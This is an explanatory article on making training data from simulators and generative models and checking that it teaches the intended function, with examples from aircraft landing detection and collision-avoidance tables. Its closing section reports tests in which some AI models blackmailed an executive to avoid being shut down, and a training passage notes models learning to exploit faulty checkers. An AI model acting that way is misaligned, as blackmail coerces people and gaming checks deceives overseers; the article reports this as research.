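# Building training sets from simulated and synthetic data, and checking that they teach the intended function

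## What does it mean for a dataset to encode a function?

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from a training set of examples instead of following rules that a programmer writes. Developers used to collect most of their examples from cameras, sensors and archives. Increasingly, they generate them with a simulator or another trained model, and these examples are called synthetic data. The training set takes the place of the detailed specification that engineers write for ordinary software, so a mistake in the set becomes a mistake in the system. Anyone who makes training data therefore has to check whether it teaches the intended function, which is harder than checking that the examples look right.

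### Inputs, targets and the learned function

Lecture slides by the Caltech computer scientist Yaser Abu-Mostafa introduce the notation with a bank that has to decide on credit applications. An input x is one application, such as that of a 23-year-old man with a salary of $30,000, one year in his job and a debt of $15,000. The output y is a verdict, good customer or bad. The bank does not know the ideal approval formula, but it has records of N past applications and their outcomes. A learning algorithm chooses from a large family of candidate formulas, picking one that agrees well with these records.

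Write f* for the intended function, the mapping from inputs to correct outputs that the developer wants the system to carry out. Write D for the training set, the pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N), in which each y is the target of its input: the answer, label, action or score attached to it. The learned function g is what the finished system computes. Training usually means searching for the g with the smallest average error on D,

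(1/N) · Σ ℓ(g(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the output moves away from the target. The intended function f* appears nowhere in this formula. Whatever reaches the algorithm of the developer's intention reaches it through the pairs, or through the choice of algorithm and model.

In Abu-Mostafa's diagram, an arrow runs from the unknown ideal function, f*, to the training examples, so the examples count as samples of f*. This is a fair approximation for old credit records. Synthetic data comes instead from a generator, which consists of a simulator or model together with its settings, sampling rule and filters. Whether the generator's examples match f* is an open question.

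Developers normally judge g by a held-out test, that is, on examples they kept out of training. The test guards against a danger that Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, describes for all data analysis: a pattern in one sample may not hold in the population from which the sample came. A good held-out score is evidence that g will match the targets on further examples from the same source. What the developer wants to know is a little different:

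- measured: the average of ℓ(g(x), y) over pairs from the source of D
- wanted: the average of ℓ(g(x), f*(x)) over the inputs that occur in use

The two quantities differ in their targets and inputs, and the first is a good guide to the second only to the extent that those targets and inputs match. The gap is easy to overlook with synthetic data, because the same generator often produces the test set too. The UK government's guidance *AI Insights* (2025) warns that a model can pass a synthetic test configured like its training set and then fail on real data.

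### Why data take the place of detailed requirements

Engineers develop safety-related software in steps, from requirements to code. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, they write high-level requirements, which specify what the software must do, and then break these down into low-level requirements, which specify how it must do it, often in pseudo-code or formulae. A programmer can then implement each low-level requirement without guessing, and a reviewer can check each step against the previous one.

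*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out that a learned system has no low-level design that anyone could trace into source code, because the training process and the model's weights take the place of source code. Engineers cannot simply write the missing design either. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of the main safety standard for road vehicles, asks, "What is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" Nobody has a good answer, and engineers turn to learning largely because they cannot write the rule.

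In exceptional cases, a dataset literally encodes a function. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) deals with two collision-avoidance systems for aircraft, HCAS and VCAS, whose correct advisories already exist as lookup tables. A neural network is used only to compress the tables. The dataset lists every discrete input with its correct output, so the same set is used for training, validation and testing, and a small extra table stores the correct advisory wherever the network gets it wrong. Here D is f* written out in full. Camera images and stretches of sensor readings can't be listed exhaustively in this way, and there is no existing table of correct outputs to copy from.

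Outside such cases the training set can only stand in for the specification. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) argues that engineers can design the training data, though not the training itself, and that these data form a large, indirect part of the design specification. It identified no widely accepted process for designing them. In *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners who build critical systems in the automotive and telecommunications industries, and identified 17 challenges. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still lists the specification bottleneck as its first challenge.

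*An Analysis of ISO 26262* raises a serious objection to using data in place of a specification. It argues that a training set is necessarily incomplete, and that training does not verify anything because the model is "correct by construction" with respect to that same set. A follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), proposes a compromise in which developers write the strongest partial specification of behaviour they can, along with a specification of the dataset.

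*Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* (Gauerhof, 2024) reprints an example of this kind, a pedestrian detector for cars approaching a crossing. At 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must find the pedestrians on or close to it, locate them to within 50 centimetres, and miss each one in no more than one frame out of five. The data requirements follow from these figures. The box that marks a pedestrian in a training image must contain the whole person and exceed the smallest such box by no more than 10% in any dimension, and the images must cover the distances at which the car has to decide. When Gauerhof and her co-authors checked a public dataset of driving videos against these requirements, they found that most of its pedestrians were far nearer than 50 metres. The written part of such a specification can therefore reveal gaps in a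 dataset, but it does not describe what a pedestrian looks like, which the detector must learn from the examples.

### Nine areas of confidence, and a landing detector

*Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* (Banks and Ashmore, 2019) argues that training data are "an abstract form" of the low-level requirements, because the data, together with the learning algorithm and the structure of the model, determine what the software does. It concludes that the data can be assessed against the criteria that DO-178C sets for low-level requirements. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) and *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) present much the same view.

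Banks and Ashmore use a fictional example in which a medium-sized unmanned aircraft has to detect that it has landed on an unprepared strip, where the usual undercarriage switch would not work. A neural network instead takes four readings (vertical acceleration, horizontal acceleration, height from a laser altimeter, and airspeed) and sorts them into four classes: in air, on approach, landing, and landed. The high-level requirement specifies only these inputs and outputs, so the training set has to define which readings belong to which class. Banks and Ashmore suppose that a light aircraft has recorded landings on various surfaces and in various conditions. Because recorded landings are expensive, and few people would deliberately land with broken sensors, a generative modelling tool uses the recordings to produce a larger dataset for training the network.

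DO-178C wants seven things of low-level requirements, and Banks and Ashmore translate these into nine areas where a developer needs confidence in the data.

| The training data… | Property of low-level requirements behind it | In the landing detector |
|---|---|---|
| relate to the intent of the high-level requirements | traceable; algorithmically correct | simple for recorded landings; for generated ones it takes detailed knowledge of the aircraft and the tool |
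| contain no bias | algorithmically correct | the weather during recording is narrower than the weather in use, and the tool can amplify the skew |
| are sufficient | compliant with high-level requirements | enough landings, of enough kinds; a gap may restrict where the aircraft can fly |
| are syntactically and semantically correct | accurate and consistent; algorithmically correct | valid formats and ranges, and distributions like those of real landings |
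| address normal and robustness behaviours | compliant with high-level requirements | landings with a failed or inaccurate sensor |
| are self-consistent | accurate and consistent | no contradictory labels on similar signals |
| conform to standards | conforming to standards | as in ordinary software |
| are compatible with the target computer | compatible with the target computer | as in ordinary software |
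| are verifiable | verifiable | as in ordinary software, though direct verification may not be possible |

Some of these are plain data hygiene, but others are design decisions. For robustness, Banks and Ashmore suggest including landings in which the altimeter reads 100 feet while every other sensor indicates a landing, because it is reasonable to expect one input out of four to fail. They consider it unreasonable to expect three to fail at once. In ordinary software, developers would write that judgement in a document, but here they express it by adding or leaving out examples.

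A dataset can fail to be self-consistent even when every label is correct. Suppose an aircraft lands very smoothly in wet conditions. Spurious reflections make the laser altimeter read too high, and the accelerometers show almost nothing. The readings look like flight, but the correct label is "landing". The dataset may then contain two nearly identical inputs with different but correct targets.

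This is worse than an ordinary labelling error because the intended behaviour depends on the state of the aircraft, but the network gets only the readings. If two states produce the same readings and need different answers, no function from readings to classes is correct on both, so f* does not exist for this choice of inputs. Training still produces a classifier. With the usual classification losses, its output for such readings approaches the share of each class among the examples that have them, so a set with nine smooth flights for every smooth wet landing leads to "in air" with about 90% confidence. In a synthetic set, the generator's settings fix that ratio, quite possibly without anyone having thought about it. More data of the same kind will not help. Banks and Ashmore suggest redesigning the system, for instance by adding another sensor.

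Each of the seven traditional properties corresponds to at least one of the nine areas. Banks and Ashmore take this to suggest that the areas are necessary, but not to show that they are sufficient. Their argument is by analogy throughout, and nobody built or trained the detector. The analogy seems weakest for the last area, verifiability, which they treat as unchanged from ordinary software even though they note that direct verification may be impossible for a learned system. A reviewer can read and judge a low-level requirement but cannot do the same for a million sensor traces. Similar demands on data nevertheless recur in later frameworks. One is AMLAS, a process for building safety arguments about learned components, which *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) applies to automated parking. Another is the European aviation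 guidance that *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) summarises.

### Two conditions for suitable data

Lydia Gauerhof, then a research engineer at Bosch, gives a much shorter test in the University of York's *Data suitability* (2021). Data are suitable when they have no under-sampling of relevant content and no unintended correlations. Even a large and varied dataset can have either problem. If a training set has too few pedestrians in shorts, a pedestrian detector may miss people in shorts. If the images lead the network to associate dustbins with pedestrians, it will report pedestrians where there are dustbins.

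Both conditions use terms that the data cannot define. "Relevant" content is content that matters to the intended function, and an "unintended" correlation is one the developer did not want, so a person must already understand f* fairly well to apply the test. Gauerhof accepts this and concludes that one has to understand the component's intended functionality within the whole system. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), a study based on interviews with practitioners, reaches the related conclusion that a dataset can be good only for a particular use.

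Gauerhof and her colleagues judged the data by the errors of a model trained on it. They trained a pedestrian detector on the driving videos, ran it on eight test sequences, and sorted its recurring errors into ten categories by hand. The detector mistook trees, signposts and statues for people, for example. In the sequences from one open square, most of the errors occurred on a snowy day, but the main problem was two pedestrians who barely stood out from the background, rather than the snow. To fix the tree errors, a developer would add images of trees and retrain, but another wrong pattern may then appear and need repair. This process has no natural end, so someone has to decide which errors the rest of the system can tolerate. It also finds only the gaps that the test sequences happen to cover.

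### What synthetic data are, and why developers make them

Kasmire and Magder, in *Not real*, give the simplest definition of synthetic data as data that someone generates rather than observes. Other definitions are narrower. The Royal Society's, which *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) adopts, requires that a purpose-built mathematical model or algorithm generate the data to help solve a data-science task. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) starts with the same wording but covers only data derived from real records, which excludes simulation. *Synthetic data*, a notice from the population data science journal IJPDS, describes the terms as unsettled, so it is useful to check what each author includes.

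The broad sense is the useful one for training sets, and it covers two kinds of data with different sources. Simulated data come from an explicit model of a world, such as a rendering engine or a model of flight dynamics. Model-generated data come from a trained generative model, such as a language model. *The Synthetic Mirror* (2025) describes the first approach as modelling the process that creates the data, and the second as learning from existing data. A simulator's errors therefore lie in equations, settings or assumptions that people can inspect, at least in principle, while a generative model's errors lie in its weights and training data. The tool in the landing example is a generative model, so if no one recorded a landing in fog, it has little information about how fog affects a landing.

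One reason to make data rather than collect it is cost. *Generative Models for Synthetic Data* (2025) lists scarcity of data and the expense of annotation among the main motives. Another reason is that the cases a developer most needs may be very rare or too dangerous to stage. *Beyond the Norm* (2025), a survey of work on market crashes, natural disasters and pandemics, starts from the problem that models of extreme events need a lot of data but little is available. Privacy is a third reason, especially in medicine and finance. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) notes that using real records directly in these fields could expose the people in them.

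Another advantage, unique to simulation, is exact targets. With recorded data, people start with samples and annotate them, for example by drawing a box around a pedestrian in a picture. A simulator starts with annotations and generates samples from them, which *Does the dataset meet your expectations?* (2020) notes can be cheaper. Because the program placed the pedestrian, it can output the exact position. But exact measurements do not guarantee correct labels. A flight simulator can report the force on each wheel at every instant, but the developer must still decide how much force counts as "landed". That is a decision about f*, and if the developer gets it wrong, the simulator will apply the wrong boundary to every example.

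### Where intention can get lost

Errors can enter at four points between the function f* that a developer has in mind and the function g in the finished system, and the landing detector illustrates all four.

The targets may be wrong, so that yᵢ differs from f*(xᵢ). If the script that labels the landing data marks every moment below two metres as "landed", it will label a low pass over the strip as a landing, and the network will learn the same mistake. A held-out test labelled by the same script will count that mistake as correct. Neither of Gauerhof's two conditions mentions wrong targets, but her list of data requirements includes correct labels. Her error analysis supports this requirement. In one of its ten categories, the detector's box disagreed with the official one, and in most of those cases the detector's box fitted the pedestrian better.

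Even with perfect targets, the inputs may not represent the conditions in which the system will be used. Suppose the light aircraft made its recordings on dry, calm days, and the unmanned aircraft then has to land on wet grass in gusts. The average error over D is a poor guide to the error on such landings. Sometimes the operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which a system should work, is itself wrong. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues give the example of a take-off component whose domain stops at Mach 0.4. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed that speed during take-off, so a dataset could match the stated range perfectly and still leave out those conditions.

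A set of examples may also fit more than one function. Rounding each of the detector's four readings to one of 100 values gives 100⁴, or 100 million, possible inputs. A million distinct labelled examples leave 99 million inputs unlabelled, so with four classes, 4 to the power of 99 million functions agree with every example. Learning algorithms favour simple patterns among these, which is why learning works at all. But the simple rule they find may not be the intended one, in which case researchers call it a shortcut. For example, if the wind was light at every recorded landing, the rule "landed when airspeed is near zero" fits the data very well, but it fails for an aircraft parked in a stiff headwind, whose airspeed indicator shows 30 knots.

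Finally, the examples may contain unintended signals. Suppose the generative tool produces slightly smoother acceleration traces than a real sensor, and most of the landings come from the tool while most of the flying is recorded. Smoothness then predicts "landing" throughout the training set, and a network can use it even though it has nothing to do with landing. Synthetic data seem especially likely to have this problem. Gauerhof and her colleagues observe that rendered images may contain different artefacts from photographs and lack the variability caused by imperfections in real scenes. Recorded benchmarks can have the problem too. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reports the criticism that researchers end up with models that exploit artefacts in the data.

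Filling a gap in a dataset can also introduce a new flaw. A developer who notices that wet landings are missing may well generate a few thousand and add them to the recorded dry ones. The set now covers the wet strip, but it also contains a new regularity, because the generator's artifacts appear in all the wet landings and none of the dry ones.

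## How is training data made in a simulator?

A generator leaves its own regularities in a dataset because it supplies every detail of the artificial examples. A simulator is a program that produces these details by running a model of some system. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) calls the record of one run a simulation trace, and developers turn these traces into training inputs and targets. A simulator that solves an equation of motion gives the same path every time it runs with the same settings. Training needs variety, so someone has to decide how to change the settings from run to run.

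### From a scenario to a stored example

Making the data starts with a list of scenario parameters, the quantities that may differ between runs. For a street scene, they might be the time of day, the weather and the number of pedestrians. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) describe a simpler case, in which two aircraft approach each other in a flight simulator and one follows the advice of a learned collision-avoidance system. They used the recordings to test a way of assessing data, not to train a network, but a training set would be made through the same steps. Anything missing from the list of parameters stays constant in every example, which amounts to assuming that it does not matter. In their vertical encounters, for instance, the other aircraft never climbs or descends, so a network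 trained on these encounters would have no examples of aircraft that do.

Next, a sampling rule picks the values for each run. In the aircraft example, the program generates random trajectories that start about 55 seconds before the closest approach. The rule determines how often each condition occurs, sometimes in ways nobody planned. For example, most of the recorded altitude differences are within 500 feet, although the stated domain extends to 2,800 feet in either direction. The rule also determines which conditions occur together, so a program that draws temperature and weather independently can easily produce snow at 30 °C.

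The simulator then computes what happens. A rendering engine calculates how light reaches a virtual camera, and a flight simulator calculates how aircraft move. Both simplify the world. Liu and David note that simulators may ignore factors such as friction, air resistance, changes in lighting and sensor delays. The program also needs a rule for how people behave. In the aircraft encounters, an automatic function carries out the advice about 30 seconds before the closest approach, so the simulation leaves out pilots who hesitate or turn the wrong way.

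A sensor model then converts the state of the simulated world into the readings a real system would get. The model would need to reproduce the weaknesses of each type of sensor. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues note in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) that lidar, which measures distances with laser light, performs poorly in fog, heavy rain and heavy snow, and that its sparse measurements can miss small objects. Foam and clothing absorb the pulses of ultrasonic parking sensors. If the sensor model leaves this out, coats in the training data will reflect sound as well as car doors do. Developers can add random noise, but Liu and David warn that artificial noise rarely captures the full complexity of real conditions.

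A program then computes the target from the simulator's internal state, using a rule the developer has written. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, count an encounter as a near mid-air collision if the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, so two aircraft that pass 101 feet apart in height count as safe. The internal state can also contain things the sensors couldn't detect, such as the position a rendering engine stores for a pedestrian completely hidden behind a van. If the labelling program draws a box around that pedestrian, no function of the image could reliably produce the target, much as with the label on the smooth wet landing. The developer has to decide how much of a person must be visible for the program to label them.

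Finally, the developer filters out unusable runs and keeps the rest for training. This requires judging what is worth learning. If a robotics team keeps only the runs in which the robot completes its task, for example, the training set will contain few examples of recovery from a failed grasp. The team should also store the rejected runs separately and record the settings, software versions and random seeds. Otherwise, if a condition is missing from the data, nobody can tell whether the sampling rule never selected it or the filter removed it.

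### Kinds of simulator

Rendering engines compute images from three-dimensional shapes, surface materials, lighting and movement. Many developers use game engines such as Unity and Unreal. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that runs on Unreal, contains vehicles, buildings and roads with realistic dimensions. Liu and David mention a project that used CARLA to make pictures of objects scarce in street-view data, such as fire hydrants, which improved object detection in real images. However, the pictures can contain only objects from the engine's library.

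Physics simulators for robots compute forces, contacts and joint movements. Their output is usually a sequence of states and actions, and the target may be an expert controller's action or a reward for success. Researchers at OpenAI used the MuJoCo simulator to train a robotic hand to manipulate objects, and the learned behaviour then worked on the physical hand. These simulators are weak on quantities such as mass and friction, which are hard to measure and strongly affect what happens on contact. Many developers therefore vary these quantities at random, a technique called domain randomisation.

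A digital twin is a model of one particular machine, building or site. Liu and David use a strict definition, in which sensor data continually update the model and the twin can control its physical counterpart. The twin of a factory can generate labelled data for that factory and trigger new measurements where the twin is out of date. Some robotics papers also call a detailed reconstruction of a scene a digital twin, even if it has no live link, so it becomes inaccurate when the scene changes. In either sense, a twin that closely matches one site may not match another.

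Learned world models differ from all of these because a neural network, rather than a person, builds the model of the world. The network learns from recordings to predict what comes next, often as video. This helps with things that are hard to model by hand, such as crumpled cloth, but there is no explicit internal state from which to read a target. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *PyRUA-DataFarm* that a video model that generates a robot's movements cannot supply exact labels for the robot's actions. An earlier system, DreamGen, infers the actions from the generated video, so its targets are estimates.

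DataFarm, which Zhang and colleagues built at Peking University and NVIDIA, avoids the problem by combining a physics simulator with a video model. A coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, receives a task description and one short recording of the robot in its surroundings. It rebuilds the scene in the simulator and writes a controller that can do the task. The simulator runs the controller from many starting positions and stores the exact actions. The video model then turns each run into realistic footage from all camera angles, guided by frames from the original recording. The main new assumption is that the footage still shows the simulated movement. A video model may add objects or depart from the simulated motion, so that the footage no longer matches the action labels. A separate reviewer therefore compares each video with the simulated run.

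Zhang and colleagues compared policies, the learned control programs, on five tasks with a real two-armed robot. One set of policies learned only from generated episodes, and the other learned from the same number of episodes in which a person steered the robot by remote control. The policies trained on generated data succeeded in 93 of 100 trials and those trained on human data in 84, which the researchers cautiously describe as a match. With a new tablecloth and coloured light, the scores were 87 and 46. This larger gap is harder to interpret because the generated episodes included other changes of appearance and the human ones did not. The test therefore favours policies trained on varied data, and human operators could also have supplied that variety with more effort.

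To isolate the role of the video model, Zhang and colleagues also rendered the same simulated trajectories conventionally, with random variation of the scene. Policies trained on these images succeeded only 26 times in the familiar scene and 21 times in the altered one. Setting up a task cost $26 on average, and each further episode cost $0.80. An hour of data cost $107, slightly less than the $117 quoted for remote control in China.

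### A table of targets for collision avoidance

ACAS X is a family of systems that warn of approaching aircraft and advise a manoeuvre. One member, ACAS Xu, advises unmanned aircraft on turns. Some ACAS X systems were not public in 2019, so Julian and Kochenderfer built two simplified open-source versions. HorizontalCAS (HCAS) advises on turns, and VerticalCAS (VCAS) advises on climbing or descending.

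These systems do not learn from sampled encounters. An optimisation program computes a score for every advisory in every state on a grid, and the scores become the targets. The program treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, which consists of states s, actions a, a reward R(s, a) and the probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′. Each score Q(s, a) starts at zero, and the program repeatedly replaces it with

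R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′).

The sum is over all next states s′, the maximum is over all next actions a′, and the discount factor γ makes the scores converge. An advisory's score is its immediate reward plus the expected value of acting as well as possible afterwards. Once the scores have converged, the best advisory in a state is the one with the highest score.

In VCAS, a state consists of the altitude difference (65 values), the vertical speeds of the two aircraft (39 values each), the seconds until they lose horizontal separation (41 values) and the previous advisory (nine values). This gives about 36.5 million combinations. The nine advisories range from "clear of conflict" to a climb or descent of at least 2,500 feet per minute.

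The probabilities come from a simple model of the two pilots. After the advice to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, the pilot accelerates upwards at between 8.33 and 16.2 feet per second squared until the aircraft reaches that rate. The average acceleration has a probability of one half and each extreme one quarter. The intruder also has three possible accelerations, up to an eighth of gravity in either direction, so every combination of state and advisory has nine possible outcomes. The pilot follows the advice in all nine. The reward penalises near collisions, alerts, reversals of direction and manoeuvres that cross the other aircraft's altitude.

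Julian and Kochenderfer's program solves this problem in a few minutes, but the resulting tables can be too large for an aircraft. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the ACAS Xu table takes up more than 2 GB even after engineers reduced it by a factor of 180, which is more than certified avionics could hold. They instead trained a neural network to reproduce the table's scores. The figures for ACAS Xu below come from the 2018 paper, and those for the simplified systems come from Julian and Kochenderfer.

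| | ACAS Xu | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | distance, bearing and relative heading of the intruder; both speeds; time until loss of vertical separation; previous advisory | the same seven, with both speeds fixed | altitude difference; both vertical speeds; time until loss of horizontal separation; previous advisory |
| Advisories | five: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right | the same five | nine |
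| Grid points | 120 million | 21.8 million | 36.5 million |
| Networks | one large network, later 45 small ones | 40, for eight of the 81 time values | nine, for intruders in level flight |
| Storage, table and networks | over 2 GB; 2.4 MB | 40.6 MB; 442 KB | 1.22 GB; 103 KB |
| Same advisory as the table | 98.0% (large network) | 97.9% | 94.9% |

The VCAS networks omit the intruder's vertical speed, so they replace only one thirty-ninth of the table, or about 31 MB. The saving is therefore smaller than it looks, but the networks still reduce the storage for that part by a factor of about 300.

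A network can match the scores closely and still give different advice, because a tiny error can reverse the order of the best two advisories when their scores are nearly equal. When Julian and colleagues trained the ACAS Xu network to minimise the ordinary squared error, it reproduced only 72–74% of the turn advisories. They then increased the penalty for underestimating the best advisory's score or overestimating the others, and the figure rose to 90–94%. Both networks had the same targets, but the second loss put more weight on keeping the best advisory ranked first.

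### Comparing the networks with the table

Because the table lists every target, a developer can check a network against it point by point. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* did this for a newer set of networks, which matched the table at 99.65% of the HCAS points and 97.77% of the VCAS points, including those with climbing and descending intruders. The networks were wrong at roughly 7,500 HCAS points and 810,000 VCAS points, and the correct advisories for these points go into the extra tables. The resulting guarantee applies only at grid points, and the system has to round any state between them to the nearest one.

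A network that disagrees with the table can be safer than the table. Julian and colleagues ran the large ACAS Xu network and the table through 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise. The probability of a near collision was 1.27 in 10,000 with the network and 1.55 in 10,000 with the table. They attribute the improvement to the network's smooth transitions between grid points, where the table uses the nearest entry. If they are right, the network approximated the intended function slightly better than the table it imitated.

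Julian and colleagues then revised the table's scores because it too often declared "clear of conflict" in the middle of an alert. The 45 small networks trained on the revised table had a near-collision rate of 1.85 in 10,000, compared with 1.47 for the table itself. One reason was that the table penalized ending an alert while the aircraft were still on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. The penalty starts abruptly at that distance, and the networks blurred the boundary. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and added it back to the networks' output. They also changed the training to account for score adjustments that the system makes in flight. The rate then fell to 1.45, about the same as the table's, although reversals remained slightly more common than with the table.

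A finite number of simulated encounters can still miss a dangerous input. Formal verification is meant to cover every input in a region. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a method for networks whose units output the larger of zero and their input. If we fix which of the two each unit outputs, the network reduces to linear equations. The solver searches for an input that violates a stated property, splitting the search into cases only when necessary. If it finishes without finding one, the property holds throughout the region.

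*Reluplex* applied this to ten properties of the 45 small ACAS Xu networks. Two of them require that a network never announce "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead within a given region, and both held for all 42 networks tested. Another property did not accurately express what the developers wanted. It required that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower, and 35 of 36 networks violated it. The researchers judged this acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory.

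One violation was a real error. With a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left", the network should either continue with "weak left" or announce "clear of conflict". The solver found an input where the network did neither and contradicted the table. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. The solver ran out of time on some questions, and one property took more than four days of computation across the networks. These properties have since become a standard test for verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each.

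Julian and Kochenderfer regard such properties as sanity checks, because a sequence of reasonable advisories can still end in a collision. Their method follows an encounter over time. It divides the possible states into small cells (653,600 for VCAS) and uses a verification tool to find every advisory the network might issue within each cell. It then works out which cells the aircraft could reach one second later, and repeats this step until the set of reachable cells stops changing. If none of those cells contains a near collision, the system is safe as long as the aircraft move as assumed.

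Both simplified systems passed, but only under narrower assumptions about motion than the table's. A proof has to rule out every accident, whereas the table can leave a very improbable one possible if that avoids many needless alerts. After "clear of conflict", for example, the VCAS table allows accelerations of up to 10.7 feet per second squared, while the basic proof allows only 3. The proof still worked when Julian and Kochenderfer widened all the limits by 5, but not by 6.

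Pilot delay caused a different problem. With a three-second delay, a pilot might still be following old advice to climb when the system advises a descent. The aircraft then passes above the intruder, the system reverses its advice again, and a near collision becomes reachable. Adding a rule against second reversals restored the proof. For HCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove safety with position errors of up to 5%, or with an intruder as fast as the aircraft itself. The method overestimates what the aircraft can reach, so these failed proofs do not show that the system is dangerous.

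Results for one set of networks do not carry over to another. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) examined larger VCAS networks and found an unsafe case in which a network advises a descent immediately after advising a climb. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a probabilistic one, but that verdict also depends on an assumed model of how the aircraft move.

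### What the table takes for granted

The scores in the table are correct only under the assumptions made in the optimisation, and the same would be true of the outputs of a network that reproduced the table perfectly.

Some of a simulator's assumptions are simplifications that experts can check against other documents. HCAS fixes aircraft speed at 200 feet per second, or about 120 knots, while *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* notes that the standards for the real systems cover speeds up to 600 knots. VCAS covers vertical speeds only up to 6,000 feet per minute, while the design maximum is 10,000. The paper estimates that a grid over the full range of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states in each part of the table, compared with 53,792 in HCAS.

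The costs are harder to check, because measurement cannot determine how many needless alerts are worth one avoided collision. Julian and Kochenderfer's HCAS proof failed when they allowed slightly more variation in how the aircraft turn, so they lowered the cost of an alert, recomputed the table and trained new networks. The new system kept the aircraft further apart and tolerated more variation, but alerted more often. Comparing the networks with their tables point by point could not have shown which cost to choose, because each set of networks approximated its own table.

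## How are training examples written by language models?

Julian and Kochenderfer could compute a target for every state because they had equations for how aircraft move and a numerical penalty for each alert. Nobody has an equation for good medical advice, or for how an assistant with access to a company's email should behave. For functions like these, developers increasingly have a trained language model write the examples, including the targets. Whether those targets match the intended function depends on the developer's instructions and on the checks that follow.

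### Demonstrations, documents and tasks

A demonstration is a prompt with a model answer. The answer may be a short reply, or a long record of an agent at work, meaning a language model that acts through tools such as a code interpreter or an email account. During fine-tuning, the model learns to predict the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SKT*, minimise

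−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs only over the tokens that the assistant wrote. The prompt and the output of the tools serve as context, and the model does not learn to produce them. Every assistant token counts equally in this sum, so the reasons, tone and asides in an answer are targets just as much as the decision it reaches.

Documents, such as a blog post about how an assistant treats confidential information or a short story about an honest machine, describe the wanted behaviour rather than demonstrate it. The model learns from the whole text, as it did in pretraining, the long first phase in which it learned from web pages and other writing.

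A task with an automatic checker contains no model answer at all. The model in training attempts the task, a program scores the attempt, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In GRPO, the method that Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, the model makes several attempts at the same task. Attempt i, with reward rᵢ, receives the weight

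Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Attempts above the mean become more likely and those below it less likely. If all attempts earn the same reward, there is nothing to reinforce, so tasks that the model always solves or always fails are useless for training. The developer's intention reaches the model only through the checker, and if the checker is faulty, the model learns to satisfy the fault.

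### From a specification to a finished set

Most pipelines follow similar steps. The developer writes a specification, such as a list of rules or a description of how an assistant should behave. One model turns it into prompts, and the same model or another drafts an answer to each. A model then criticises each draft against the specification and rewrites it. Filters discard examples that break a rule or that a judge, usually another language model, rates poorly. Finally, the developer removes duplicates.

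Prompts need to be deliberately varied, because a model given the same request many times tends to repeat itself. In *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 practitioners and 10 experts on responsible AI, from 14 organisations in the United States. Some practitioners gave the model hand-written seed examples to paraphrase, or a template to fill in. Others had it adopt a persona, which produced more varied text but also more irrelevant text.

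One practitioner wanted prompts that reflected many social and cultural identities, but found that all the responses were about tacos. A single example mentioning Mexican food had entered the pipeline and overridden other instructions. Removing duplicates would not have helped if each response mentioned tacos in different words, but another practitioner described measuring diversity mainly by counting how many of a thousand outputs were not redundant. A third asked a model for synonyms of the words in a list of test prompts. For "red", it offered other colours but also "bloody", and the practitioner did not know what other meanings had entered the set.

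Kapania and colleagues found that most of the 29 people they interviewed checked their data by reading some of it, which they called "spot-checking" or "eyeballing". One team graded examples by the generator's own confidence in them, and recognised that this was circular. The interviews date from the summer of 2024, and a group this small can't represent a whole industry. But the bottleneck in checking that they describe seems hard to avoid, since a model can write examples much faster than anyone can read them.

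### How Anthropic changed Claude's safety data

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which models from several developers sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas. In one test, an assistant reading a company's email learns that it is about to be shut down and that the man responsible is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic investigated this behaviour in its Claude 4 models and changed the training data.

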